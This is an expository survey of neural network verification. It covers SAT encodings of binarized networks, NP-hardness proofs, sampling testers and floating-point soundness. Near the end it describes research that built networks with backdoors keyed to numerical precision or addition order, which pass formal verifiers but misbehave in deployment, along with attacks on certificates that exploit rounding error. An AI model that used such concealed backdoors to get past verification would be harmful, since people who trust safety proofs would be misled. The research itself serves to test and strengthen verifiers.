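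Because of this symmetry, some verification questions have the same answer whatever the weights are. Suppose the output is +1 or −1 and the input set is symmetric about zero, so that it contains −x whenever it contains x. If F(x) = +1, then F(−x) = −1, so the property "the output is always +1" is false for every such network, and one evaluation is enough to find a counterexample.

Goyal and Dutta prove that it is computationally hard to decide whether any input of ±1 values makes a binarized network output +1. If the network has no biases or ties, the answer is always yes. Their proof depends on biases, since it computes "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" as sign(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2). Without the 2, this neuron would output the majority of its three inputs.

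In a bias-free classifier, replacing x with −x changes the sign of every label's score, so the label that ranked first now ranks last. If the pixels are ±1, −x is the photographic negative of x, so the classifier cannot give a digit and its negative the same label unless all the scores are equal. This symmetry does not answer the robustness questions that Singh and colleagues ask, because the set of images within a few pixel flips of a given image is not usually symmetric about zero.

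Ties can remove the restriction entirely. If sign(0) = +1, the expression sign(sign(z) + sign(−z)) equals +1 for every z, because the inner sum is 0 when z is non-zero and 2 when z = 0. Two layers without biases can therefore produce a constant, which later layers can use as a bias.

Steps that output 0 or 1 supply a constant after only one layer. For every non-zero z,

step(z) + step(−z) = 1.

With 0/1 steps, two first-layer neurons with opposite weights and no biases have outputs that add up to 1, except at inputs where z = 0. If a second-layer neuron gives both of them the weight b, they add b to its total, just as a bias would. A second-layer neuron that gives both the weight 1 and all others the weight 0 outputs 1, which passes the constant on to the third layer. Setting all biases to zero therefore effectively removes them only from the first layer. This is still a serious restriction,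 because every boundary must then pass through the origin, so the network in the heating example could not switch at 18 degrees.

Removing the bias from h gives step(x₁ + x₂) − step(x₁ − x₂). On the unit square, the first neuron is on everywhere except at the origin, where both neurons are off, so the output is never negative. The output also never exceeds 1 for any input. All three properties in the opening table therefore hold for this doubly simplified network, although f violates two of them.

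### A neuron as a counting constraint

Binarized networks limit both weights and activations to two values, although some versions also allow weights of 0. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) translates such a network exactly into a Boolean formula. A SAT solver, a program that searches for truth values that make a formula true, can then verify the network.

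Their example is a neuron with two inputs of ±1, weights 1 and −1, and a bias of −0.5. Batch normalization then adds 0.1, divides by 2, multiplies by 0.12 and adds 0.1. The neuron outputs +1 when the result is at least zero:

0.12 × (x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 + 0.1) / 2 + 0.1 ≥ 0.

Rearranging this gives x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1.267 (to three decimal places). Since x₁ − x₂ can only be −2, 0 or 2, rounding the threshold up to −1 does not change the neuron's output for any input. Rearranging and rounding in this way removes every real-valued constant without approximation.

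The next step turns the sum into a count. An input agrees with its weight if their product is +1. The weighted sum is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, so a neuron with n inputs and an integer threshold C outputs +1 exactly when the number of agreements is at least (n + C)/2, rounded up. In the example, (2 − 1)/2 rounds up to 1, so at least one input must agree. The neuron therefore computes "x₁ is +1 or x₂ is −1", and it outputs −1 only for the input (−1, +1).

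A SAT solver usually needs its formula as a list of clauses, each of which says that at least one of several statements is true. Let a, b and v stand for "x₁ is +1", "x₂ is +1" and "the output is +1". Three clauses describe the neuron:

- not v, or a, or not b
- v, or not a
- v, or b

Larger neurons need extra variables to count the inputs that agree. Narodytska and colleagues use a variable r(i, j) for the statement "at least j of the first i inputs agree". This variable is true if r(i − 1, j) is true, or if input i agrees and r(i − 1, j − 1) is true. A neuron with 100 inputs that needs 50 agreements takes about 5,000 extra variables.

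The formula for a robustness question combines the clauses for all the neurons with limits on the pixels and the condition that the label is wrong. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the network is robust on that image.

### The first measurements

Narodytska and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons on three sets of handwritten digits. The networks were 95.7% accurate on ordinary MNIST, 71% on rotated digits and 70% on digits with photographs behind them. The researchers chose 200 correctly classified images from each set and allowed 300 seconds per question. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses.

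On ordinary MNIST, with each pixel allowed to change by one grey level, the solver answered 180 of the 200 questions, in an average of 77 seconds each. To speed up the search, the researchers also split the formula in two. The solver proposes outputs for the first block of the network and checks whether the remaining blocks could turn them into a wrong label. If not, it rules out those outputs and others that fail for the same reason. This method gave the following results for digits with photographs behind them:

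| Largest change per pixel | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grey level | 138 | 53 | 9 |
| 3 grey levels | 21 | 98 | 81 |
| 5 grey levels | 4 | 112 | 84 |

The encoding is exact, but at three grey levels the solver still ran out of time on about 40% of the images.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, avoided the extra variables by building counting constraints into the solver itself. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*. Suppose a neuron is on exactly when at least two of the statements "a", "not b" and "c" are true. If the neuron is off and c is true, the other two statements must be false, so the solver can immediately set a to false and b to true. Jia and Rinard report that this change alone made verification more than a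 hundred times faster than with an unmodified solver.

They also trained networks to be easy to verify. A small convolutional network for MNIST with 81% of its weights at zero took an average of 756 seconds per question, and the average would have been higher if the solver hadn't stopped after an hour on the hardest ones. A similar network with 84% zeros, spread more evenly across its layers, took 0.002 seconds, and its accuracy was only 0.24 percentage points lower.

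For larger networks, Jia and Rinard also penalized high counting thresholds during training. On CIFAR-10, a weak penalty cut the average solving time from 206 seconds to 0.010 seconds but reduced accuracy from 53.91% to 40.80%. The short times therefore apply to networks trained to be easy to verify, and another binarized network of the same size could take far longer.

### Comparison with ReLU networks

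Jia and Rinard compare their networks with ReLU networks of the same architecture, for which Xiao and colleagues had published exact results. In the table, verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. Each cell gives the figure for the binarized network first, then the ReLU network. The permitted change is the most that any pixel's value may change, on a scale from 0 to 1.

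| Dataset, permitted change, network size | Verified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1, small | 89.29% / 94.33% | 97.44% / 98.68% | 0.016 / 5.47 |
| MNIST, 0.3, small | 66.42% / 80.68% | 94.31% / 97.33% | 0.015 / 7.12 |
| MNIST, 0.3, large | 77.59% / 59.6% | 96.36% / 97.54% | 0.118 / 203.84 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, small | 26.13% / 45.93% | 46.58% / 61.12% | 0.027 / 66.08 |
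| CIFAR-10, 8/255, large | 22.55% / 19.8% | 35.00% / 42.81% | 0.178 / 421.86 |

The binarized networks were hundreds or thousands of times faster to verify. Much of the difference comes from the time taken to build the formulation, which was about 402 of the 422 seconds for the large ReLU network in the last row.

Jia and Rinard describe the verified accuracy of binarized and ReLU networks as comparable in most cases, which is generous to the binarized networks. The binarized network had the higher verified accuracy in only two of their eight comparisons, the third and fifth rows above. In those two cases, the ReLU verifier reached its time limit on 24.1% and 5.4% of images. If the ReLU networks were robust on all of those images, their verified accuracy would be 83.7% and 25.2%, higher than that of the binarized networks. The figures for the large ReLU networks also cover only the first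 1,000 test images. The results clearly show that the binarized networks are faster to verify, but not that they are equally robust.

### Later progress

In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) verify binarized networks with integer programming, which optimizes a linear formula over whole numbers. They tested nine MNIST networks with error rates from 2.3% to 7.5%. They limit the total change to an image across all 784 pixels, where changing one pixel from black to white counts as 1.

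For the largest network, with hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons, an older formulation could prove robustness within an hour to total changes of up to 0.64 on average. The new method raised this to 3.88, equivalent to changing about four pixels completely. For the smallest network, both methods reached 7.23. Each average is over ten images. The figures measure what the methods could prove, so the lower ones for the largest network do not show that it was less robust.

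Kim and Luedtke also had to extend two earlier results about the constraints for a single neuron, because both assumed that every bias was zero. Methods that require zero biases would exclude many ordinary binarized networks, because batch normalization usually gives the trained neurons non-zero thresholds, as it does in the two-input example.

Yang and colleagues address errors in the solvers. Their solver writes a proof that a separate program checks, and this checking program has been proved correct. The network was robust in 125 of 960 robustness questions, and the solver produced checked proofs for 124 of these, with a limit of 500 seconds each. When it didn't write proofs, the solver was about twice as fast as Jia and Rinard's, and both answered all 960 questions. While developing the proof checker, Yang and colleagues found a bug in their solver that would have been hard to find with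 ordinary testing.

Because most of the networks failed the robustness test, Yang and colleagues also estimated how many of the permitted changes alter the label. Their program adds random constraints that each cut the number of solutions roughly in half, counts the solutions that remain, and scales the result back up. With their settings, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. They obtained checked estimates for 827 of the 960 questions. They describe the networks that earlier logic-based methods can handle as toy-sized, with hundreds of neurons and a few layers, but credit Jia and Rinard's solver with reaching thousands of neurons.

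### Training with steps and the meaning of a verdict

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. A small change before a step usually doesn't change the step's output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and training cannot start. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which uses the step when computing the output but replaces it with its input z when computing the gradient. Many versions also set the gradient to zero when z is outside the range from −1 to 1. Froese and Hertrich prove that finding the best weights for a step network is NP-hard even with only two inputs. They prove the same for ReLU networks, so the practical difficulty specific to steps comes from the gradient.

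Artificial gradients also make tests of robustness less reliable. A common attack follows the gradient to find a small change to an image that alters its label. Jia and Rinard trained a large CIFAR-10 network with a standard artificial gradient, and it classified 22.79% of images correctly under this attack. Exact verification showed that it was robust on only 11.13%, so the attack had missed counterexamples for about half of the images that had seemed robust. When they adjusted the artificial gradient during training to strengthen the attack, the two figures were 24.69% and 20.08%.

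Despite these difficulties, people train binarized networks and run them on small devices, where they save memory and energy. The step function is part of such a network's design, so an exact verification result applies to the network itself. The rest of the analysed model must also match what runs on the device. Narodytska and colleagues added two layers that convert grey-scale pixels to ±1, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Their proofs apply only to devices that process images the same way.

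Replacing the ReLUs of a trained network with steps turns totals of 0.01 and 100 into the same output, 1, although the later layers learned their weights from outputs that distinguished the two. As in the opening example, a verdict on the new network therefore may not apply to the original. Retraining after the replacement may restore the accuracy, but it also changes the weights, so a verdict on the retrained network still may not apply to the original.

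## Complexity results proved on simplified networks

Narodytska and colleagues verify a binarized network by translating it into a Boolean formula and giving the formula to a solver. Hardness proofs instead turn a formula into a network, so a fast verifier for such networks would also provide a fast way to solve the formula. The networks in these proofs are artificial and usually very simple, so how broadly each theorem applies depends on which simplifications its proof uses.

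### What hardness means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length N, such as N² or N³. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3SAT. Its input is a list of clauses, each consisting of three literals (variables or their negations) joined by "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Such a choice is easy to check, but every known algorithm for finding one takes exponential time on some inputs.

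A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A reduction from 3SAT is enough to prove that reachability is NP-hard. Such a reduction is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every formula into a network and a specification with the same answer. Verification is the negated question, so it belongs to co-NP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a short certificate.

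### From a formula to a network

Sälzer and Lange illustrate their reduction with this formula:

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Small groups of neurons, called gadgets, imitate the logical operations:

- not(x) = 1 − x
- or(x, y, z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z), which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1
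- and, which adds up the outputs of the clauses and equals 3 exactly when all three clauses are true

| Input (x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The last row shows why these gadgets are not enough. A network accepts any real number as input. If every input is ½, the three literals in each clause add up to more than 1, so every clause counts as true. The formula then gets the full score even if it has no solution.

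A fourth gadget excludes such inputs:

bool(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½.

The bool gadget computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The specification requires the gadget to output 0 for every input and the sum to be 3. Some input meets the specification exactly when the formula has a solution. The network grows in proportion to the formula, so the translation is fast.

### Flaws in earlier proofs

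Two earlier groups had claimed the same theorem, but Sälzer and Lange found that both proofs went wrong in the step that converts real numbers to truth values. Katz and colleagues (2017) used the gadget ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), with a small ε, and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. They intended this to admit only inputs within ε of 0 or 1, but it admits every input between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1, for example, the input ½ gives 0, which is allowed. The all-½ input in the table would therefore count as a solution. Katz and colleagues repaired this step in a later version.

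Ruan and colleagues (2018) used a number's sign to represent a truth value, so any negative number stood for false. But the signs of two numbers do not always determine the sign of their sum. For example, 2 + (−3) is negative, while 2 + (−1) is positive. Two inputs that represent the same truth values can therefore produce different results, and some real inputs meet the specification without corresponding to any solution of the formula. Goyal and Dutta avoid this problem in their proof for images. Their first layer compares each pixel with 127.5 and outputs −1 or +1, so later layers add only these two values.

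Katz and colleagues' argument that reachability is in NP also had a gap. They used the input as the certificate without showing that a suitable input with a short description always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern of the ReLUs. Once this pattern is fixed, linear programming can decide reachability in polynomial time. A solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution of polynomial length, which also fills the original gap.

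### How simple a hard network can be

The reduction still works with a single hidden layer and a single output. For the example formula, the network is

F(x) = |x₀ − ½| + |x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| + |x₃ − ½| − ReLU(1 − x₀ − x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃).

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so F has 11 hidden neurons. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the absolute values add up to at most 2, and they reach 2 only when every input is 0 or 1. The last three terms, one per clause, can only lower the total, so the output can reach 2 if and only if the formula has a solution. For instance, F(1, 1, 0, 1) = 2, but F(1, 1, 0, 0) = 1 because the third clause is false, and the all-½ input now gives 0. Proving that F is less than 2 on the whole cube is equivalent to proving that the formula has no solution.

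The problem can also remain NP-hard when connections are limited. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks in which each ReLU receives only one input, as long as other neurons can add values without an activation function. If every neuron is a ReLU, two inputs per neuron are enough to make the problem NP-hard.

In the proof for networks limited to the weights and biases −c, 0 and d, they represent truth values with the gadget

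d − c·ReLU(−cx) − c·ReLU(dx),

which is zero only at x = 1/c and x = −d/c². These two numbers stand for true and false. With c = d = 1, they are 1 and −1. (The published "or" gadget for this theorem has a sign error. With c = d = 1 and exactly one true literal, it outputs −1 where the proof needs 1. Multiplying each of its inputs by −c once more corrects the error, so the theorem stands.)

This restriction still allows non-zero biases, and the proof depends on them. The first term of the truth-value gadget, d, is a bias. Without biases, a network that outputs zero at some input also outputs zero at every positive multiple of that input, so no bias-free gadget can single out two non-zero numbers. The theorem for the narrower set of −c and c requires a more complex input specification and does not permit a bias of zero. Where the construction needs a zero bias, it uses extra inputs with fixed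 values to cancel the bias.

Deleting the biases from F would have a similar effect, because |x − ½| would become |x|, which does not separate 0 and 1 from the numbers between them. These theorems therefore do not show whether bias-free networks are hard to verify.

### Bias-free networks with few inputs

Froese and colleagues answer this question and also show how the difficulty depends on the number of inputs, d. They study positivity, the problem of deciding whether a network's output is greater than zero for at least one real input. If there is no such input, the network satisfies the property "the output is never positive".

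An NP-hard problem can still be manageable if some feature k of the instance is small. It is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to k if an algorithm solves it in time g(k)·Nᶜ, where N is the size of the instance, g is any function, and the exponent c does not depend on k. With N = 1,000 and k = 10, a running time of 2ᵏ·N is about a million steps, while Nᵏ is 10³⁰. W[1]-hard problems are probably not fixed-parameter tractable. W[1] is the lowest level of a hierarchy that continues with W[2], W[3] and so on, and most researchers believe that each level contains problems harder than those below it.

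The obvious algorithm for positivity lists all linear regions and uses linear programming to find the largest output on each. With d inputs, the first hidden layer of n neurons divides the input space into at most about nᵈ regions, and each further layer can divide every region into about nᵈ smaller ones. With h hidden layers, the algorithm takes about nʰᵈ steps, times a polynomial factor. For layers of 100 neurons, the estimate is 10⁴ regions with two inputs and one hidden layer, 10⁸ with two inputs and two hidden layers, and 10²⁰ with ten inputs and one hidden layer.

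To show that no algorithm can do much better, Froese and colleagues start from a problem about graphs. Each node has one of k colours, and the problem is to decide whether the graph contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other (a clique). The network has one input per colour, and its value selects a node of that colour. Each node has a number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. For example, two red nodes could have the numbers 1 and 2, two green nodes 4 and 8, and a blue node 13. If a red and a green number add up to 6, they must be 2 and 4.

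The network adds up narrow spikes of height 1. Each input has a spike at every number of its colour, and each pair of inputs has a spike wherever their sum corresponds to an edge of the graph. If nodes 2, 4 and 13 are all connected, the input (2, 4, 13) reaches three node spikes and three edge spikes, for a total of 6. If the graph has no suitable clique, the total never exceeds 5. The network then subtracts 5, so its output is positive for some input exactly when a suitable clique exists. Replacing the biases with an extra input, as described earlier, gives a bias-free network with k + 1 inputs.

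Positivity is therefore W[1]-hard with respect to d, even with one hidden layer and no biases. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture, 3SAT with n variables requires time exponential in n. If it is true, the exponent in the running time of any clique algorithm must grow in proportion to k and, by the reduction, the exponent for any positivity algorithm must grow in proportion to d. Listing the regions is then essentially optimal, although this bound does not rule out an algorithm with half the exponent, or one that is fast on most networks but slow on a few.

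Adding layers makes the problem even harder. With h hidden layers, positivity is W[h]-hard with respect to d, again with all biases zero. When h is at least 2, each input in the proof specifies a variable to set to true, and the layers evaluate alternating "and" and "or" operations. For ReLU networks in general, the exponent must also grow in proportion to the number of layers when the number of inputs is fixed.

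Verifying bias-free networks goes from easy to hard when the number of inputs rises from one to two. With one input, two evaluations are enough, as explained earlier. With two inputs and unlimited depth, Froese and colleagues prove that surjectivity is NP-hard. Surjectivity depends only on whether the bias-free version of the network takes both positive and negative values, so a fast positivity test for bias-free networks would also decide surjectivity quickly. No such test exists for two inputs unless P = NP.

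Other questions about the same networks can be easier. Deciding whether a network ever maps two different inputs to the same output vector is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to d for one hidden layer, but not for two. Even approximating the maximum output within any constant factor is NP-hard.

### How the activation and the inputs change the complexity

A network whose neurons have no activation function computes a single affine function, whatever its depth. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, shows that reachability, verification and several kinds of robustness can then be decided in polynomial time, because they reduce to linear programs. With ReLUs, verification and deciding whether two networks compute the same function are both co-NP-complete. Verification stays in co-NP for other piecewise linear activations.

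Networks with a limited number of ReLUs fall between these cases. Sälzer and Lange's polynomial-time result for such networks, mentioned earlier, assumes real-valued inputs. Czumaj and Sohler (2025) prove in *Property Testing of Computational Networks* that if every input must be 0 or 1, three ReLUs are enough to make the problem NP-hard for bias-free networks with one hidden layer.

Their reduction starts from the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8, which add up to 16, the network is

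−|(3x₁ + 5x₂ + 8x₃)/16 − x₄/2| + x₄/16,

with two ReLUs for the absolute value and one for the last term. The input (1, 1, 0, 1) puts 3 and 5 in one group, which makes the absolute value zero and the output 1/16. Moving to (1, 0, 1, 1) gives groups of 11 and 5 and an output of −2/16. The output can be positive only if x₄ is 1 and the groups are equal. The input x₄ does the work of a bias here, although the network formally has none. With real inputs the question would be trivial, because setting the first three inputs to ½ and x₄ to 1 always gives a positive output.

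The hardness proof of Goyal and Dutta mentioned earlier shows that reachability is NP-complete with sign activations and inputs of ±1. Their "and" gadget for m clauses is sign(C₁ + … + Cₘ − (m − 1)). Its weights are all ±1, but its bias, −(m − 1), is not binary and grows with the formula. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that sign and step activations, like the ReLU, keep such problems within NP or co-NP even with real inputs. Steps and ReLUs differ more in special cases, such as networks with a single input.

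Verification may be much harder with smooth activations. Wurm points out that a computer cannot evaluate some sigmoid functions exactly, so even comparing two outputs of a network may be impossible. With an activation similar to the exponential function, verification might be as hard as a problem in logic that nobody has proved decidable, so there may be no algorithm for it.

All these theorems assume that the verifier knows every weight exactly. Wurm also considers weights that may lie anywhere in a given range, for example because faults can change the stored values. Reachability is then ∃ℝ-complete even without activation functions, which makes it as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class ∃ℝ contains NP and is probably larger. The difficulty comes from multiplying unknown weights by unknown neuron values, and it remains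 even when the ranges are very narrow. In Soltanalian's theorem about noisy weights, by contrast, the noise occurs once and the verifier then sees the resulting weights.

### Finding circuits inside a network

Researchers who try to explain how a network works often look for a circuit, a small set of neurons that reproduces some behaviour on its own. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analyse this search for multilayer perceptrons, which are ordinary feedforward networks. One problem they study is to find, given a network, a single input and a number u, a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on that input.

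Verifying a network on a single input only requires running it once, but finding a small circuit for that input can still be NP-hard because the number of possible sets of neurons is exponential. The problem is also fixed-parameter intractable with depth as the parameter, so using shallow networks does not remove the difficulty. If the circuit has to match the network on all inputs, the problem combines a search over circuits with a check over inputs. This kind of combination places some circuit problems at a level above NP. Wurm places the detection of certain backdoors at the same level, because it requires determining whether some trigger works on every input.

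Adolfi and colleagues study networks with biases. They treat the largest bias as one of seven possible parameters of the network, along with the largest weight, the depth and several measures of size. Each of their hardness results therefore applies to bias-free networks only if it holds when the largest bias is zero.

Weaker requirements make the search easy. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit, which may contain unnecessary neurons but has at least one known neuron whose removal changes the behaviour. To find one for a single input, a program can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit consists of the neurons that were present just before the change, and the known neuron is the one whose removal caused it.

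### Testing a network by sampling its weights

Czumaj and Sohler also give a positive result. They ask whether a network ever outputs a number above 0, but accept an approximate answer. Their basic networks have one hidden layer of m ReLUs, n inputs that are each 0 or 1, one output, no biases, and weights between −1 and 1. An output above 0 counts as 1, and any other output counts as 0.

The tester must, with high probability, accept every network that outputs 0 on all inputs and reject every network that is far from doing so. A network is far if no change to a fraction ε of the weights in each layer can make it output 0 on all but a fraction δ of the inputs. The tester may accept or reject any other network.

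The tester selects random sets of input and hidden neurons, reads the weights between them and checks every possible input to this small network. It adds a bias to the small network's output to allow for sampling error. If the original network is far from always answering 0, some input must produce an output of at least a constant times εnm, which is large enough to detect in the sample. Regardless of the network's size, the tester reads at most a constant times ln²(1/(ελ))/ε⁶ weights, where λ is the permitted probability of error.

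Sampling weights can be much better than running the network on random inputs. Czumaj and Sohler construct networks that their tester rejects, but for which finding a positive output by trying random inputs would take an exponential number of attempts. But the guarantee may be of little use for networks of ordinary size. With ε and λ both equal to 0.1, the formula gives a sample of about 21 million weights before the constant factor, while a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons has about a million.

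The definition of "far" is also very demanding. Czumaj and Sohler prove that every sufficiently large network of this kind is close to one that outputs 0 everywhere, or to one that outputs 1 everywhere except at the all-zero input. With 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.01, changing about 5% of the weights in each layer is enough to turn the network into one of these. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a particular network has no counterexamples. A tester that never rejects a correct network would have to read a number of weights that grows at least linearly with m.

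The result extends to any fixed number of hidden layers and to several outputs, but the required width grows quickly. In the version for layers of equal width, a network with two hidden layers needs more than 12 billion neurons per layer when ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The fraction δ must also be measured over inputs drawn uniformly from all combinations of 0 and 1, which real images do not resemble. If the distribution can be arbitrary and the tester has only samples from it, the number of queries must grow almost in proportion to n.

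The theorems do not cover biases. If biases were limited to the range from −1 to 1, like the weights, the hidden-layer biases would change the output by at most m. This is small compared with εnm when n is large, so the argument might still work. For biases that grow with n, such as that of a neuron that switches on only when most of its inputs are 1, the argument would need a different justification.

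### Hard classes and trained networks

Sälzer and Lange write that the conditions for NP-hardness are "easily met in practical applications". This is true of classes of networks, because any architecture that allows biases, ReLUs and arbitrary weights includes their one-hidden-layer networks as special cases. The theorems of Froese and colleagues extend this to architectures without biases. Wurm proves that the familiar problem of deciding whether a classifier's label stays the same near a given input is co-NP-complete, although the reduction uses an unlimited distance, so "near" includes every possible input.

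The claim does not apply to individual networks, because NP-hardness describes how running time grows over an infinite family of networks. A network whose weights come from the restricted set can still be easy to verify. The network f of the opening example uses only the weights and biases −1, 0 and 1, which is the restricted set with c = d = 1, and a few lines of algebra are enough to prove or disprove each of its three properties.

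Shrinking the input box can make one trained network easier to verify, but it doesn't make the problem easier for a whole class of networks. In the 3SAT construction, shrinking the cube by a factor of 100 and multiplying the first-layer weights by 100 gives an equally hard question. A trained network's weights are fixed, so a smaller box around the same input leaves fewer neurons that can switch between on and off inside it, and the rest behave like linear functions. If k neurons can still switch, verification needs at most 2ᵏ linear programs, so even a very large network can be easy to verify on a small enough box.

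Sälzer and Lange also conclude that useful classes of networks with polynomial-time reachability are unlikely to exist. Their theorems support this for classes defined by layers, connections and permitted weights, but a class could also be defined in other ways, such as by a limit on the number of undecided neurons or by a particular training method. Useful restrictions already exist for related problems. Froese and colleagues show that one measure of how strongly a network's output reacts to input changes is NP-hard to compute in general but takes polynomial time for networks built to compute only convex functions.

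Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis as a way to find out which problems can be solved without extra assumptions. They also say experiments suggest that it gives a lower bound on real-world complexity, because current methods often disagree or find circuits that do not reproduce the network's behaviour. Hardness could explain those failures, but so could weak heuristics, and a worst-case theorem sets no lower bound for trained networks.

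Practical questions can also be harder than the ones in the theorems. Sälzer and Lange give the example of an X-ray classifier that should never miss a hairline fracture. Linear inequalities on pixel values cannot describe the set of images that show a fracture, so verification would require a richer specification.

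## Assuming exact arithmetic

In the complexity theorems, inputs, weights and sums are real numbers, but a computer stores each number with limited digits and rounds most results. In exact arithmetic, Sälzer and Lange's bool gadget, ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, is zero only at 0 and 1. In float32, a common 32-bit number format, it is also zero at x = 2⁻³⁰, because ½ − 2⁻³⁰ rounds to ½. The program therefore computes a slightly different function from the one in the theorem.

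### A sum that depends on its order

The first neuron of the opening example adds three terms, x₁ + x₂ − 1. Float32 keeps 24 significant binary digits, so neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 2⁻²³ apart, or about 0.00000012. With x₁ = 2⁻³⁰ and x₂ = 1, the result depends on which terms the computer adds first:

- (x₁ + x₂) − 1 gives 0, because 2⁻³⁰ + 1 rounds to 1.
- x₁ + (x₂ − 1) gives 2⁻³⁰, the exact answer, because x₂ − 1 is exactly 0.

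The two results differ by less than a billionth for the ReLU network f, but the step version h outputs 0 in one case and 1 in the other. A classifier's label can change just as abruptly, because it depends only on which score is larger.

Numerical analysts usually assume that each operation returns the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where δ is at most u in absolute value. For float32, u is 2⁻²⁴. *TAO* (2025) uses this model to derive a bound for n terms added one after another:

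|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γ · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

The bound requires (n − 1)u to be less than 1. It depends on the absolute values of the terms, not their sum. In the example, the absolute values add up to about 2 while the exact sum is only 2⁻³⁰, so the rounding error can be as large as the sum itself. For a neuron with 784 inputs, γ is about 0.00005 in float32. If the absolute values of the weighted inputs add up to 10, the rounding error is at most about 0.0005.

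### Rounding in the verifier, in the network and across machines

Most verifiers calculate in floating point too. If rounding makes an upper bound slightly too low, the verifier can "prove" a false property. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, describe a significant gap between the theoretical soundness of verifiers and their implementation. A verifier can close this gap by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, or by calculating with exact fractions, which is much slower.

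Rounding in the deployed network is a separate problem. Even if a verifier makes no errors of its own, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic applies to a slightly different function from the one the deployed program computes. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard show that an attacker can exploit this difference. They searched for inputs almost exactly at the permitted distance from the point where the label changes, so that a tiny rounding error was enough to make a certificate false.

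The same weights can also compute different functions on different machines. One processor may add the terms of a sum from left to right, while another splits them into groups and adds the groups in parallel. Ten terms can be added in 34,459,425 ways, so a verifier cannot simply try them all.

### Why an exact verifier can still be wrong

*On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) illustrates the problem with the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in float64, a 64-bit format that can store only even whole numbers above 2⁵³. The last column shows the range that a verifier obtains by rounding its bounds outwards.

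| Order | Result in float64 | Range from outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

Both ranges contain the exact sum, 2⁵³ + 2, but the second row's range does not contain the first row's computed result. A verifier that adds the terms in the second order would prove that the sum is greater than 2⁵³, which is false on a machine that uses the first order. A verifier that uses exact fractions would make the same mistake, because it would also obtain 2⁵³ + 2.

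In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity distinguish theoretical soundness, which means bounding the exact output, from practical soundness, which means bounding the output that the deployed program produces. To test verifiers, they built networks with a backdoor (hidden harmful behaviour) that depends on the numerical precision or the order of the additions. Such a network behaves correctly under the verifier's assumptions but misbehaves under others. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

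The researchers designed these networks to deceive, so the result does not show that ordinary training produces networks like them. The result matters most when someone receives a network from an untrusted supplier and relies on a proof of its safety.

A verifier can allow for an unknown order of operations by using a bound that holds for all orders. In the example, γ times the sum of the absolute values is about 2, which covers the results of both rows. Szász reports two new verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that take the order into account. According to Szász, only this approach can bound the effect of these backdoors, but in February 2026 the work was still awaiting publication.

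### Ordinary networks and altered ones

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) studies a fast type of robustness proof. A classifier's margin is the score of its chosen label minus the score of a competing label. Suppose moving the input by a distance r changes the exact margin by at most L·r. Then if the margin at an image is greater than L·ε for every competing label, the chosen label stays the same within a distance ε of that image. L is usually an overestimate, which might leave enough slack to cover rounding errors.

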